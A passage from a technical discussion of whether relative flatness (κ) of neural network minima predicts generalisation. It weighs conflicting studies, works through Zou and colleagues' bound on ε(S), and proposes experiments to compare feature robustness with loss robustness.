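
However, these runs measure κ⁺, so they don't refute the claim for κ itself. Opazo showed that adding the same vector to every weight row raises κ⁺ but leaves κ and all the predictions unchanged. A network could earn part of the reward this way and still have a small κ. Recomputing κ for the saved networks would show whether it was high in the runs that generalised well.

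### Evidence against a general correlation

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* cites a broader 2023 critique of the link between sharpness and generalisation, by Maksym Andriushchenko and others. They compared sharpness measures across modern networks and found that sharpness often correlated poorly with generalisation and instead varied with training settings such as the learning rate. In several cases, sharper networks did better on shifted data, the reverse of what Zou and colleagues report.

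*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) argues that sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn and isn't a reliable sign of poor generalisation. It reports that weight decay, data augmentation and SAM often lead to both sharper minima and better performance. This conflicts with Yoo and Yoon's finding that several augmentation methods led to flatter minima.

The closed form for κ suggests one way that a better network can be sharper. In a two-class model whose feature vector points in the same direction as w₁ − w₂, κ is about 0.43 if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and about 0.008 if it gives 0.9999. Weight decay keeps weights small and often makes predictions less extreme, so it can raise κ even when it improves accuracy on new data. A correlation that exists among networks with the same training loss can therefore reverse among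 networks with very different losses. This might explain part of the disagreement between Petzka and colleagues' LeNet-5 results and the later studies, but it can't explain all of it, because the studies also use different networks, data and sharpness measures.

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* replies that many criticisms concern older flatness measures, which change when one rescales the layers. It leaves open whether those criticisms also apply to relative flatness. Jean Kaddour and others found that training for flatness doesn't always help. *FAM* replies that the theory predicts a benefit only for tasks with locally constant labels. This reply would be more convincing if someone first measured label constancy on each task and then used it to predict where flatness would help.

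### κ as a stand-in for both definitions

Even a perfect correlation between κ and generalisation would not decide between feature robustness and loss robustness, because κ serves as a proxy for both. Petzka and colleagues use it to approximate averaged feature robustness at small δ, and Zou and colleagues use it to bound ε(S).

Their bound covers a network with one hidden layer of random, fixed ReLU units and trained output weights. Suppose that in each cell, the training point with the highest loss lies within a distance r of a point where the loss is lowest. Suppose also that within a cell, the Hessian of the loss in the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then, with a certain probability over the random weights,

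ε(S) ≤ ½r² · [ (n′ + O(q/m)) · κ + 4Lr/3 ]

where q is the number of inputs, m is the number of hidden units, and n′ is a whole number no larger than n. The factor n′ is there because κ combines all the training examples, while ε(S) depends on the worst one. If n′ is large, a small κ doesn't guarantee a small ε(S). A large κ doesn't imply a large ε(S) either, since the inequality is only an upper bound. In their image experiments, Zou and colleagues also train all the layers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to those networks. They also ran an experiment with ridge regression, in which a stronger penalty lowered both sharpness and the loss on shifted data, but they report only κ and the test loss for it, not ε(S).

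Comparing the definitions requires estimating both kinds of robustness on the same networks. An experiment could start with several feature extractors trained on separate data and then frozen, so that the features and any cells based on them don't depend on the training sample. One would then train many heads on each extractor with different settings, stop them all at the same training loss, and use a large test set to estimate each network's generalisation gap.

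Feature robustness is easy to estimate directly. For each training example, one moves the feature vector a distance δ‖φ(x)‖ in random directions and averages the change in loss. Only the head has to run. The estimate needs no second derivatives, so it also works at values of δ where κ is a poor approximation. The assumption about labels still needs a check, for example by counting how often feature vectors within that distance of each other belong to different classes.

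Loss robustness takes more work to measure. One could fix the cells in advance with unlabelled images, as Kawaguchi and colleagues do, and then search each occupied cell for the largest difference in loss from a training example. The search gives only a lower limit on the true maximum. The worst value over all cells would probably be close to the loss ceiling for almost every network, so it would vary too little to predict anything. The weighted average over cells from Xu and Mannor's proof would be more useful. The images in this search must not come from the test set used to measure the gap, because the estimate would then already contain information about the gap.

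Comparing how well the two kinds of robustness predict the gap also requires many networks. Suppose they correlate with the gap at 0.6 and 0.7 and with each other at 0.5. Detecting the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 with 80% probability at the 5% level would take roughly 370 independent networks, over three times as many as in the LeNet-5 experiment. Including κ as a third predictor would show whether it still helps predict the gap once the measured robustness is known.

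The most informative networks to measure would be those on which the two definitions disagree. One could, for example, pair extractors that give similar features on the training images but differ in how strongly they magnify changes to the input. With the same head, feature robustness would be nearly equal within a pair, while loss robustness with cells in input space would usually be worse for the more sensitive extractor. A larger generalisation gap for the more sensitive extractor would favour loss robustness as the predictor. If the gaps were the same, the extra sensitivity would not matter for average performance, and feature robustness would be the better predictor.
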